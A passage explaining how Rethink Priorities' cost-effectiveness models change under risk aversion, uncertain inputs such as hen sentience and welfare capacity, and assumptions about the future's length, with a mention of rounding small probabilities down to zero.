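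A fairly mild aversion to making no difference can change the ranking. Suppose a person can either save 10 people for certain or take a chance of saving 1,000. Expected value favors the chance if it is above 1 percent. Rethink Priorities finds that someone who insists on at least 3 percent would not want to support any of the catastrophic-risk projects in the model. A function r(p) = p^k with k of about 1.3 gives this threshold. C still came first at that value in the earlier calculation, but there work on C had no chance of doing harm.

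The inputs are uncertain, and many are guesses. The hens' high score depends on assuming that there is about a 90 percent chance hens are sentient and that, if they are, their capacity for welfare is on average 0.29 times a human's. The model leaves out diminishing returns and indirect effects, and its catastrophic-risk projects are stylized examples, so the scores don't measure the value of any particular AI safety programme.

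The length of the future matters as much as the decision rule. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, an overview of the same series, reports that if only the next few generations count, work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as work on animal welfare and probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as work on global health.

Rethink Priorities still calculates expected values for its own decisions. It thinks this usually gives the same answer as first rounding very small probabilities down to zero. It also plans to check the results against risk-weighted utility and a related theory, to find projects that look good under several rules. Hayley Clatterbuck, who helped Duffy develop the models, published a defence of rounding down in July 2024, according to *Risk aversion*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum.
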